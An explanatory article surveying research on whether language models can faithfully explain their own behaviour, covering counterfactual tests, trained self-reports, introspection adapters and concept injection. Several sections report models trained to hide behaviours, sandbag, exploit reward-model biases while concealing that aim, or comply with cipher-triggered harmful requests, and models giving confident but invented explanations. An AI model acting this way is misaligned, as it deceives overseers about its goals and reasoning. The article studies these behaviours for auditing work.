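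This result concerns tools rather than self-explanations, but it also shows how much an outsider can work out from the transcript.

In the second experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to judge such claims about their own transcripts. They then asked each model whether removing a user's stated opinion would change its verdict on a personal dispute, a question the training hadn't covered. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B always answered no. After training, Qwen3-8B answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, up from none. On new CHIVE investigations, both trained models performed about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

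The training probably taught the models facts about their behaviour that an outsider could also learn. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same when they swapped the two models. They found no evidence of privileged access, although they mention another study that did find some, using planted hints with the same two models.

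Teaching models to answer an open question such as "Why did you do that?" was harder. Karvonen and colleagues gave the models' explanations to five observer models, which predicted the effects of edits. With explanations from the untrained models, the observers predicted no better than they did from the transcript alone. After training, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

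### Where self-explanations do help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues got a more favourable result with a different kind of task. They gave 18 models short descriptions from seven datasets and had them make and explain yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. One dataset consisted of moral dilemmas about who should die in a traffic accident.

The researchers then took similar cases from the same datasets, generally differing in no more than two features. Five other models predicted what the first model would decide in the new case. They always saw its original decision, and made one prediction without its explanation and one with it. Because a high starting accuracy leaves less room for improvement, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

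normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain would be one third. A negative value would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

Explanations from each of the 18 models raised average accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The normalised gain also varied by subject, from 6% for the moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models don't always make the same decision twice. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who knew the model's most likely decision in every case would have reached a normalised gain of only 78%. The gain from its explanations was 36%.

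A sensible explanation might help an observer whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different family's model that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

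The self-reports pass Nisbett and Wilson's test because they were more informative than an outsider's explanations. But replacement explanations from other models still provided about nine tenths of the benefit, and the small advantage that remains might not come from introspection. Some models wrote out their reasoning first and could draw on it when explaining their decisions, though the Gemma models didn't and still had an advantage, the smallest of the five. Some explanations also came before the decision and could have influenced it.

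For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made a wrong prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls these explanations "highly misleading", and its conference abstract calls them "egregiously misleading". In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Following the principle would have meant letting the car continue both times, so the victims' gender had evidently affected at least one decision.

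Larger models weren't reliably better. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B had the worst rate, 15.1%, but among the stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate (7.8%) than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash (5.8%). An average gain across thousands of decisions therefore gives a user little assurance about any single explanation.

### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

A user could also ask the model which edit to the prompt would have changed its response, with a question like "What would I have had to write for you not to comfort me?" The user can easily test the answer, a self-generated counterfactual, by making the suggested change and running the model again in a new conversation.

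An edit can pass this test without explaining much. For example, the chatbot could correctly say that it wouldn't have comforted the user if she had asked for a pancake recipe, but this would reveal almost nothing about whether it responded to her worry or to the medical subject. A useful answer has to name a change just large enough to alter the response.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on both requirements. In one task, the models used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran each model on every combination of age and education, so they knew where its predictions changed and the smallest edit that would change each one.

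When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the income prediction, the models' suggestions worked 97% of the time on average, but they were often much bigger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, when asked for a more expensive house, OpenAI's o3 often gave the largest one in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate in the income task fell to 36% because the models changed too little. No model found the smallest successful edit in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

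Random variation can't explain most of these failures. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of the model's unsuccessful edits failed with every wording. Its predictions were mostly consistent, but the edits it suggested didn't match them.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found much better results for large models. They asked ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The models then tried to reverse their own answers by making small edits to the text. The smallest models succeeded in 4% to 51% of cases, depending on the task and model family, and the largest in 87% to 94%.

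The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" can reverse the verdict of a bad film review for almost any reader, so making that edit doesn't require knowledge of the particular model. General knowledge isn't enough to find the age at which Llama starts to predict a higher income, because that age is specific to Llama. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text an edit preserved, rather than whether a smaller edit would have worked. Their finding that model size matters may therefore partly reflect that larger models are better at editing text.

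They also found that explanations can look more human without being more faithful. In one condition, the models first listed the words they said had caused their answer and then edited only those words. The edits were usually smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but they weren't consistently better at reversing the models' answers. For Qwen-2.5 72B on film reviews, the success rate fell from 94% to 83%.

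Kalyvas and colleagues used a method from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024). In that paper, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy found that faithfulness depended heavily on both the model and the task. They concluded that self-explanations can't generally be trusted, and saw no reason to trust free-form ones more just because nobody can test them this way.

### Asking whether a suggestion mattered

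Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) returned to planted hints in *Did the Model Use That?*, but also counted the opposite error, in which a model credits a hint that made no difference to its answer. They tested eleven frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,708 factual questions in which the user suggested an answer. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none".

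To test whether a suggestion influenced the model's answer, the researchers removed it and ran the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it in at most one of the four reruns. They counted it as not influential if the model hadn't originally given the suggested answer, or if it gave that answer in at least three reruns. They excluded the remaining cases, in which the model had originally given the suggested answer and repeated it in exactly two reruns.

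They then averaged each model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions. A model that always wrote "none" would score 0.50, as would one that always named the user's suggestion. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had determined the answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. GPT-5.5 scored highest, naming the suggestion in 55% of the cases where it had determined the answer and 23% of the cases where it had made no difference.

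The study also suggests that planted hints affect models' answers less than they used to, but still have some effect. Wrong suggestions changed the frontier models' answers in at most 6% of cases for trivia questions, and in 3% to 12% for questions that invite common misconceptions. Because the study used so many questions, suggestions still changed each model's answers at least 126 times.

A model could be accurate about one kind of influence and not about another. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.96 when Zhou and colleagues put an answer key in the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which users normally don't see), but only 0.53 on users' suggestions. GPT-5 never named the answer key in the 8 cases where it had mattered, though that is a small sample. So a chatbot that correctly names the user's worry as a trigger could still fail to mention a hidden instruction to be warm.

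Training helped here too. Zhou and colleagues replaced the last line of a model's replies with the result of the reruns and trained the model on the corrected replies, a method they call CREDIT. The scores of four open models rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90 on a separate set of questions. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on examples involving users' suggestions, its score on examples involving a search tool's output fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to attribute its answers either to the user or to nothing. The researchers don't claim that the improved models introspect.

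### Why the results differ

The most direct conflict is between the results of Karvonen and colleagues, whose observers gained nothing from untrained models' explanations, and those of Mayne, Kang and colleagues, whose observers always gained on average. The strength of the observers can't fully explain the difference, because even the weaker observers in the CHIVE study gained nothing. The choice of models doesn't seem to explain it either, as both studies included Qwen models.

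Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks made the difference, and this seems right. In a medical record, the features that influence a model's decision are often ones anybody would mention, such as chest pain or blood sugar. CHIVE selects surprising behaviours, which are likely to have causes people wouldn't think of. Nisbett and Wilson's account of people's explanations predicts this pattern. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' results, since "because you suggested it" is an unusual reason to give for a factual answer, even when it is true.

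The tests also require different levels of precision. An explanation that cites a person's age can help an observer predict a model's decisions, even if the model couldn't name the age at which its decision would change. The models in the two studies led by Mayne could therefore have had similar knowledge of their own behaviour, although one result was encouraging and the other discouraging.

Comforting a worried person is an ordinary response, so a chatbot that attributes its comforting reply to the user's worry has a good chance of being right. But other models and most people would make the same guess. Users most need an explanation when the actual trigger is something odd, which is also when the chatbot's explanation is least reliable.

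### What changing the prompt leaves open

All of these experiments test claims about what in a prompt triggers a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations don't cover the network's internal computation or the training data that produced a behaviour. For example, CHIVE found that the parameter names max and min trigger Gemma's error, but not how Gemma came to associate those names with the ends of a range. Gemma probably learned the association from ordinary code that uses the names that way, but renaming the parameters can't confirm this.

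Editing the prompt can provide some evidence about whether a model pursues a goal within a conversation. For example, to test whether a chatbot chooses its words to calm the user, a researcher could add to the user's message that her sister kept saying "we'll get through this together" and that it made her feel more alone. A chatbot with that goal should now avoid the phrase, so using it would be evidence that the chatbot doesn't have the goal. Avoiding the phrase would be weaker evidence that it does, because a model could have learned to avoid wording that users complain about without representing how they feel.

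Changing the prompt is even less likely to reveal what purpose a habit served in training. Two chatbots could respond in the same way to every edit, even if the habit's purpose was to reassure users in one and to give good advice in the other, with reassurance as a side effect. A researcher would correctly conclude that worry triggered the habit in both, but could not tell the two purposes apart without knowing how each model was trained.

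## Experiments on models whose trained behaviour is known

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model, just as they can plant a hint in a prompt. They fine-tune the model on examples until it behaves that way, then ask it about itself in a new conversation. They can check its answer against the behaviour they trained.

Suppose a developer fine-tuned a copy of the comforting chatbot to write "we'll get through this together" only to people who mention a hospital. In a new conversation, the developer asks the copy whether it has any unusual habits. The model can't find the answer in the transcript, which contains only that question. General knowledge of why people comfort each other wouldn't help either, because it doesn't single out hospitals. If the model reliably names the habit, the information must come from its weights.

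That would still not show how the information gets from the weights into the answer. Fine-tuning could change both how a model behaves and how it describes itself, without the description depending on the behaviour.

### Habits that nobody described to the model

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour, such as taking risks or avoiding them, but no example stated that the model was risk-seeking or cautious. According to the summary in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models could still report their new tendencies with significant accuracy. This is roughly the reverse of the Pangolin experiment, in which a model trained on a description of a behaviour adopted it.

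"Risk-seeking" is a broad label, and a model could apply it correctly while having little information about how it makes any particular choice. Plunkett and colleagues therefore tested whether models could report the details. They invented 100 shoppers, each of whom always made the same kind of purchase. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random number from −100 to 100 to set how much the shopper cared about it, and the shopper chose the option with the higher score:

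score = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + w3·a3 + w4·a4 + w5·a5

Here a1 to a5 are the option's values on the five attributes, converted to a common scale, and w1 to w5 are the shopper's preferences. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each shopper. The examples showed the options and the choice, but never the preferences.

Fine-tuning doesn't instil preferences perfectly, so the researchers also measured which preferences each model had learned. They had each model make 50 new choices for each shopper and estimated its preferences from those choices. These estimates correlated .84 (GPT-4o) and .87 (GPT-4o mini) with the intended preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to state only how much each attribute counted. The table shows how well these reports correlated with the preferences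 estimated from the models' choices.

| Preferences and reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, reported by the fine-tuned model | .54 | .50 |
| Planted preferences, reported by the original model | .10 | −.01 |
| Planted preferences, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Native preferences, before training on accurate reports | .46 | .40 |
| Native preferences, after training on accurate reports | .71 | .70 |

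The second row checks whether models could guess the planted preferences from common sense. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, although most people would guess that a buyer wants high ones, and models without the fine-tuning could hardly predict the preferences at all. The fine-tuned models predicted them much better, although their correlation of .54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation.

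For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The resulting correlations approach .80, which they say is the highest correlation found for people reporting preferences of this kind.

The last two rows show whether the training generalised. The researchers introduced 100 new shoppers without planted preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, so the models used whatever preferences they already associated with each character. Reports about these native preferences improved too, so the models had learned more than how to repeat planted numbers. But the researchers had not randomised the native preferences, so common sense could help the models report them. Another model might guess Jean Valjean's choice equally well, so these reports may not pass Nisbett and Wilson's test.

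Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models introspect. They acknowledge that fine-tuning the models to have the preferences might, as a side effect, have disposed them to report those preferences accurately.

### One adapter for many models

Betley's models could describe themselves without being trained to, but Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) call that ability unreliable. In *Introspection Adapters*, they tried to make it reliable with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model without changing its other weights.

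The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, into hundreds of variants with known behaviours. One variant mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject. Another introduced new errors when asked to fix spelling. The researchers then attached the same adapter to many variants in turn and trained only the adapter, so that each variant would describe its own behaviour when asked general questions about its habits. The questions were much the same for every variant but the correct answers were different, so the adapter couldn't succeed with one fixed answer and had to use something in each variant's weights.

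A second stage of training reduced invented reports. The researchers paired each accurate report with a less accurate one about the same variant, and trained the adapter to prefer the accurate one.

The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as deferring to users or subtly favouring one country's interests. The models had also been trained not to confess to these behaviours. An automated investigator questioned each model, with or without additional tools, and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations when the investigator had the adapter, compared with 53% when it had the next-best tool. The adapter by itself produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

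These criteria are generous, because an investigator with ten guesses needs only one correct guess to succeed, and a description can be quite vague and still be graded correct. For a model that writes overlong answers, "I have issues with response length" counts as correct under the grading instructions, although it leaves unclear whether the answers are too long or too short.

The adapter also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models that lacked the behaviours in its training set, the models often claimed those behaviours anyway, especially the original Llama. They also tried it on two models that a team involving the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Some form of sandbagging appeared in 33.0% of these models' reports and in 15.8% of reports from comparable models that didn't sandbag. At those rates, if one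 model in ten sandbagged, fewer than one in five reports of sandbagging would come from a sandbagging model.

The details of the claims were often wrong too. The reports typically described a model that answers questions on some topic incorrectly unless the user gives a password, which was how the sandbagging variants in the adapter's training worked.

A habit such as comforting worried users poses a further problem because it would normally be part of the released model, not added later. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours, one of which was giving uniformly positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When they added the behaviours after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of the reports described them. When the behaviours were already in the model from which they made all the variants, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. The adapter had learned mainly to report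 how a variant differed from its starting point, so it was less likely to report a behaviour that the starting point already had. The lower rates were still an improvement, since the models never reported either behaviour without an adapter.

### What the reward-model sycophant left out

The developers of one model in the study trained it to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that this was the reason for its behaviours. A reward model with such a bias gives higher scores to answers with a feature that doesn't make them better, which might be the word "together". Shenoy and colleagues used a version of this model built on Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of 52 behaviours that exploited different biases.

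They asked the model 100 general questions about itself. It reported 2 of the 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with the adapter, including one that it had generalised to without direct training. But it never stated that it was optimising for reward-model scores, the aim that connected all 52.

This result comes from only one model, and the omission has several possible explanations. The model's developers had trained it not to disclose the aim, and the adapter may have overcome that training only for individual behaviours. The adapter was also trained mostly to describe behaviours, usually one per model. Or the model may never have learned the aim as a single thing it could report. Its training could have produced 52 separate habits that are connected only in the researchers' description.

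Some of the explanations the adapter was trained on gave a reason. One was "I downplay fire risks to cause harm", for a variant that imitated a harmful character. That reason came from the description of the character. The researchers measured how often their variants showed the trained behaviours, but this couldn't establish that a variant had the character's aim. A model can therefore learn to add "to cause harm" to a report because the phrase belongs to the standard description, just as a chatbot may learn to add "to reassure you".

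It is also unclear what the researchers would have learned about the training from a full confession. The developers used invented documents and demonstrations to instil the aim, so an answer such as "I do this to please reward models" would have described a goal they had tried to give the model, without showing that rewards had favoured the 52 behaviours during training.

In another test, Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally in plain text. The adapter, combined with a program that summarised the reports, revealed the willingness to comply at least once in seven of the nine models, but the reports did not mention the cipher that triggered it. The researchers explain that the names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning, so the models had never learned to produce them in their own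 replies.

### Plausible guesses and privileged access

Training a model to explain itself can merely teach it what such explanations usually contain, as the adapter's invented passwords show. When Shenoy and colleagues included variants that imitated helpful experts in the training examples, the adapter reported certain harmful AuditBench behaviours 25.6% of the time instead of 40.5%, apparently because it had learned to expect harmless behaviours.

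But guessing can't explain all of the adapter's success, since the same adapter produced different correct reports for different models. Shenoy and colleagues also found, using Qwen3-14B, that a minimal adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of one spread across all layers. They infer that the model already held the information in an accessible form and that the adapter mainly helps the model report it.

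A stricter control, which Karvonen and colleagues also used, is to train a second model on the same facts about the first and see whether it does equally well. With this control, *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. Plunkett and colleagues point out, as the paper also acknowledges, that a model could succeed by self-simulation. It could work out internally what it would answer and then describe that answer, without any information about why it would answer that way.

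*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied the control to explanations. In one task, a copy of Qwen3-8B was trained to predict how the original's answers to multiple-choice questions would change if a planted hint were removed. The copy was exactly right in 83.4% of new cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, was right in 58.1%, and Qwen without this training was right in 8.9%.

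In another task, the trained models predicted what would happen if the researchers changed Qwen's internal activations as it completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The trained copy of Qwen predicted 64.0% of the results exactly, and Llama predicted 54.1%. The hint task compares the two models more fairly because both read the same text, whereas this one required Llama to interpret activations from a different network.

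A third task suggests that this advantage comes from having similar internals, so closely related models can share it. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe which inputs activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B's own descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 for accuracy. Two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1, while Qwen scored 70.3. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored only 58.5, so the models had learned to do more than reuse descriptions they had seen.

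Self-simulation may explain why Li and colleagues found privileged access and the CHIVE study didn't. Li and colleagues' question about a hint includes the whole exam question, so Qwen can simulate its answer without the hint, using the same network that would produce that answer. In the CHIVE study, the model would have to simulate how often a behaviour would occur in 30 long responses to an edited prompt, which is much harder.

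Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to explain the original, which they kept fixed. Training changes the copy, so its explanations are, strictly speaking, about an earlier version of itself.

### Explanations that follow changes in behaviour

Researchers can also use a change in a model's behaviour to test whether its explanations merely imitate its training data. Suppose they record how the model behaves, train it to explain those records, and find that its behaviour has changed slightly in the meantime. A model that only imitates its training data will keep explaining the old behaviour, so explanations that match the new behaviour must depend on something other than the records.

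Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Introspective Coupling*, mainly with Qwen3-8B. In one illustrative example, the original model answers A when the question includes a hint and B when it doesn't. The training data therefore states that removing the hint changes the answer. After training, the model answers B with or without the hint. The faithful explanation is now that the hint makes no difference, although no training example contained that explanation.

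Where the old records and the new behaviour disagreed, the trained model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments about Reddit posts, and 63% for refusals. For the moral judgments, the model was asked whether retelling the story in the first or third person would change its verdict. Refusals could depend on the role the user claimed to have. Guo and colleagues call this match between explanations and new behaviour introspective coupling. They also checked that the new behaviour hadn't become easier for any outside model to explain.

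The effect depended on a part of the training that kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without it, behaviour drifted further, and the explanations matched the old records better than they matched the new behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers kept updating the records but deliberately made some wrong. Coupling appeared when at least about 70% of the records agreed with the model's current behaviour and broke down at 60%.

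Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because coupling also persisted when the researchers trained Qwen on records of Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations about itself did fall, from 88% to 69%. Guo and colleagues report that an experiment with different learning rates was also evidence against agreement as the only cause.

The most direct test of the guessing objection used invented questions full of nonsense words. The model was trained to give particular answers to these questions but never to explain those answers. It then explained its behaviour on them with 90.5% accuracy. A model that had learned to explain itself without seeing these questions could predict this behaviour only at chance level. General knowledge can't have helped, because the questions had no correct answers.

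Coupling also appeared in the network's activations. When the researchers altered activations in a way that changed an answer, the explanation usually changed too. The correlation between the two effects was .89, compared with .53 in the model without coupling.

While training Qwen to explain its responses to hints, Guo and colleagues also trained it on warm, empathetic dialogue, which is known to make models more likely to agree with users. Qwen's explanations changed along with its behaviour, even though it had no new records of that behaviour to learn from. The developer of a comforting chatbot, for example, could use such explanations to notice that the model had become more suggestible. The explanations wouldn't show that the warm dialogue was responsible, because Qwen only had to say whether removing a hint would change its answer.

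### Rewarding agreement between explanation and behaviour

The methods described so far need researchers to provide correct explanations. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of these with a reward for consistency. It has the model explain itself in one conversation and act in another, then rewards the model when the explanation fits the action.

They first tried this with 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and its own probability of landing heads. They trained a model to produce realistic sequences of flips for every coin, but told it the probabilities for only half of them. They then applied the consistency reward to 40 of the remaining coins and kept the other 10 for testing.

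They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect reports, 0 for reports no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones. On the 10 test coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64 when they compared the reported probabilities with the model's own flips. A model trained on the correct probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Ten coins is a small sample, but a coin's name gives no clue to its bias, so plausible guessing wouldn't produce this result.

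In the second experiment, Pres and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B Instruct state rules for when it would refuse a request, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write requests that Llama should refuse under those rules. At first Llama refused only 36% of them. After training that changed only the explanations, it refused 92%.

As a control for guessing, Gemini also predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests with and without the rules. The rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse before training, but provided 81% of the largest possible improvement afterwards.

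An explanation that rules nothing out can easily be consistent. Pres and colleagues report that models often settled on the rule "be safe" for every situation. That rule may be true by the model's own standard of safety, but it doesn't help anyone predict when the model will refuse. The researchers prevented such vague rules by requiring each rule to specify what the model would and wouldn't write, and by using judges with conflicting ethical views, who tend to disagree about vague rules.

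The same reward can also change the behaviour to fit the explanation. When it was used this way, the model's failure rate on a test with harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%. This is useful for safety, but it makes a correct self-explanation harder to interpret. Suppose a chatbot comforts everyone but claims to comfort only worried users, and training then makes its behaviour fit the claim. The claim will now be correct, but it helped cause the behaviour it describes.

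### Explanations of origin

These experiments scored reports of preferences, habits, probabilities, refusal rules and the effects of changing an input or activation, but none scored an explanation of where a behaviour came from. Li and colleagues suggest that similar training could teach models to summarise the training examples that influenced them, but did not try it.

A model that passes the existing tests might still fail this one. It can work out what it would do without a hint by simulating itself, because the network can process the question as if the hint weren't there. But it can't simulate how it would behave without its training, because it has no earlier version of itself to run.

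Researchers could test such explanations with existing methods. They could train two chatbots until they comfort worried users equally often, rewarding one for reassurance and the other for good advice, and then ask each why it comforts users. If both answered "to reassure you", at least one would be wrong about the purpose of its habit.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Planted behaviours are easier for a model to report than most habits of a deployed chatbot. Researchers usually add them to a finished model in one short round of training and can describe each in a sentence. A chatbot's habit of comforting people, for example, may have developed alongside many others over several stages of training, and researchers may have no written description of it to check the model's answer against.

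In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published for their own purposes. They compared each one with its original model on 1,523 harmful requests to measure whether fine-tuning had made it safer or riskier on topics such as fraud or cyberattacks. They then trained adapters to make the models report these changes, many of which the models' developers had probably not intended.

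The reports were much weaker than those about planted behaviours. For models and topics that were both new to it, the standard adapter averaged 35.3 out of 100, barely above the 33.7 for always giving the most common answer in the training data. An adapter that processed the changes from fine-tuning separately reached 41.3. Models without an adapter scored 14.9, worse than random guessing.

Yoshida and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to make the same judgments. It scored 36.8 on the new models and topics, and did better than either adapter on new topics for models it had been trained on. An outside program could therefore extract much of what the models reported from their activations, at least when the report was only "safer" or "riskier". Unlike the probe, the adapters could also produce longer descriptions of how behaviour had changed,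 but these were less accurate for topics outside the adapters' training.

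## Measurements inside the network

A chatbot asked "Why did you write that?" has to run its network again to answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the answer therefore can't be a real self-explanation. It comes from "simply another execution of the language model", which predicts likely words just as the first run did. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to refer to the training data, weights or activations that produced the original output. If the second run has no access to that information, its text can't reflect it. Sarkar calls these answers "exoplanations" and wants chatbots to warn users that they can't explain their own behaviour.

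The argument depends on that "if". A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes activations for every token. A mechanism called attention lets the computation for a later token use activations from earlier ones. When the comforting chatbot explains why it said "we'll get through this together", it can therefore use the activations from which it predicted "we'll", as well as the words of the transcript. Even if the company's servers deleted those activations between messages, processing the same transcript again would reproduce them, apart from small rounding differences.

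Sarkar is right that the second run can't look up the training data. But researchers can measure or change the activations that produced the original sentence to test whether an explanation draws on them.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers looked inside the network and found that it had used a different method.

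The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

To find these paths, the researchers trained a second network to imitate many of Haiku's internal calculations. This network uses features, which are units that are mostly inactive and tend to respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

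The imitation has a reconstruction error of about 22% in its largest version for Haiku, so the researchers checked the paths by altering features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed, the size path mostly survived, and Haiku answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 plus 9 does. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, which fits this pattern less well because 6 plus 6 ends in 2.

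The last-digit feature also helped with text that doesn't look like a sum. To complete a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to predict 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in language models of various sizes, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. Altering one group changed the corresponding digit of the answer.

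Haiku's explanation was partly right, since the last digit did depend on the 6 and the 9. But the paths the researchers traced did not include carrying a 1.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to Haiku learning to add and to explain addition through different processes. Training on sums favours any internal calculation that makes "95" more probable after "36+59=", and many different calculations can do this. Training on explanations favours text like the explanations people write, which usually describe carrying when the sum involves two-digit numbers. Neither kind of training compares the explanation with the calculation unless developers deliberately add that comparison, as in the experiments on trained self-explanation. A chatbot could likewise learn to comfort people and to explain comforting through separate processes.

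Measurements can also confirm what a model writes about its own steps. When Haiku wrote out its reasoning for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that it did use the square root of 64. But when it needed the cosine of 23423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have.

### Reporting an injected concept

The addition case is one unfaithful explanation from one model, so other explanations may still draw on activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for cases in which they do. Lindsey used a method called concept injection, which involves putting a known state into the network and then asking the model about it.

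Lindsey first needed a pattern of activations, or vector, to stand for each of 50 words:

vector for a word = activations for "Tell me about [word]" − average activations for the same request with other words

Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a vector to the activations while the model processed the question and wrote its answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. Without this rule, the model could have written the word first and inferred from its own text that something was influencing it.

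Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the vector was injected at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to answer "yes", and found that they didn't for unrelated questions to which the normal answer was "no".

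These results are hard to explain as plausible guessing, because nothing in the transcript indicated which of the 50 words Lindsey had chosen. But the ability was fragile. When the prompt only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection. Models that had only been pretrained were no more likely to report an injection when there was one than when there wasn't.

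A successful answer could also contain invented details. In one example, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, and the model connected it with loudness and described it as "overly intense". The experiment could confirm the detection and the connection with loudness, but not the claim about intensity.

### A word the model never chose

Concept injection tests whether a model can report a state that is present while it answers. To explain an earlier sentence, a model needs information from tokens it has already processed. Lindsey tested this case in another experiment.

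Lindsey gave the model a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly, asked what word came to mind, and filled in "bread" as the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically apologised and called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the vector for "bread" added to the activations before the reply, and the model accepted the word as intentional and gave a reason. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) reports that the model claimed to have been thinking of a short story in which "bread" followed a line about a crooked painting. The model then backed away from this odd explanation, but in another example it confidently gave an invented reason.

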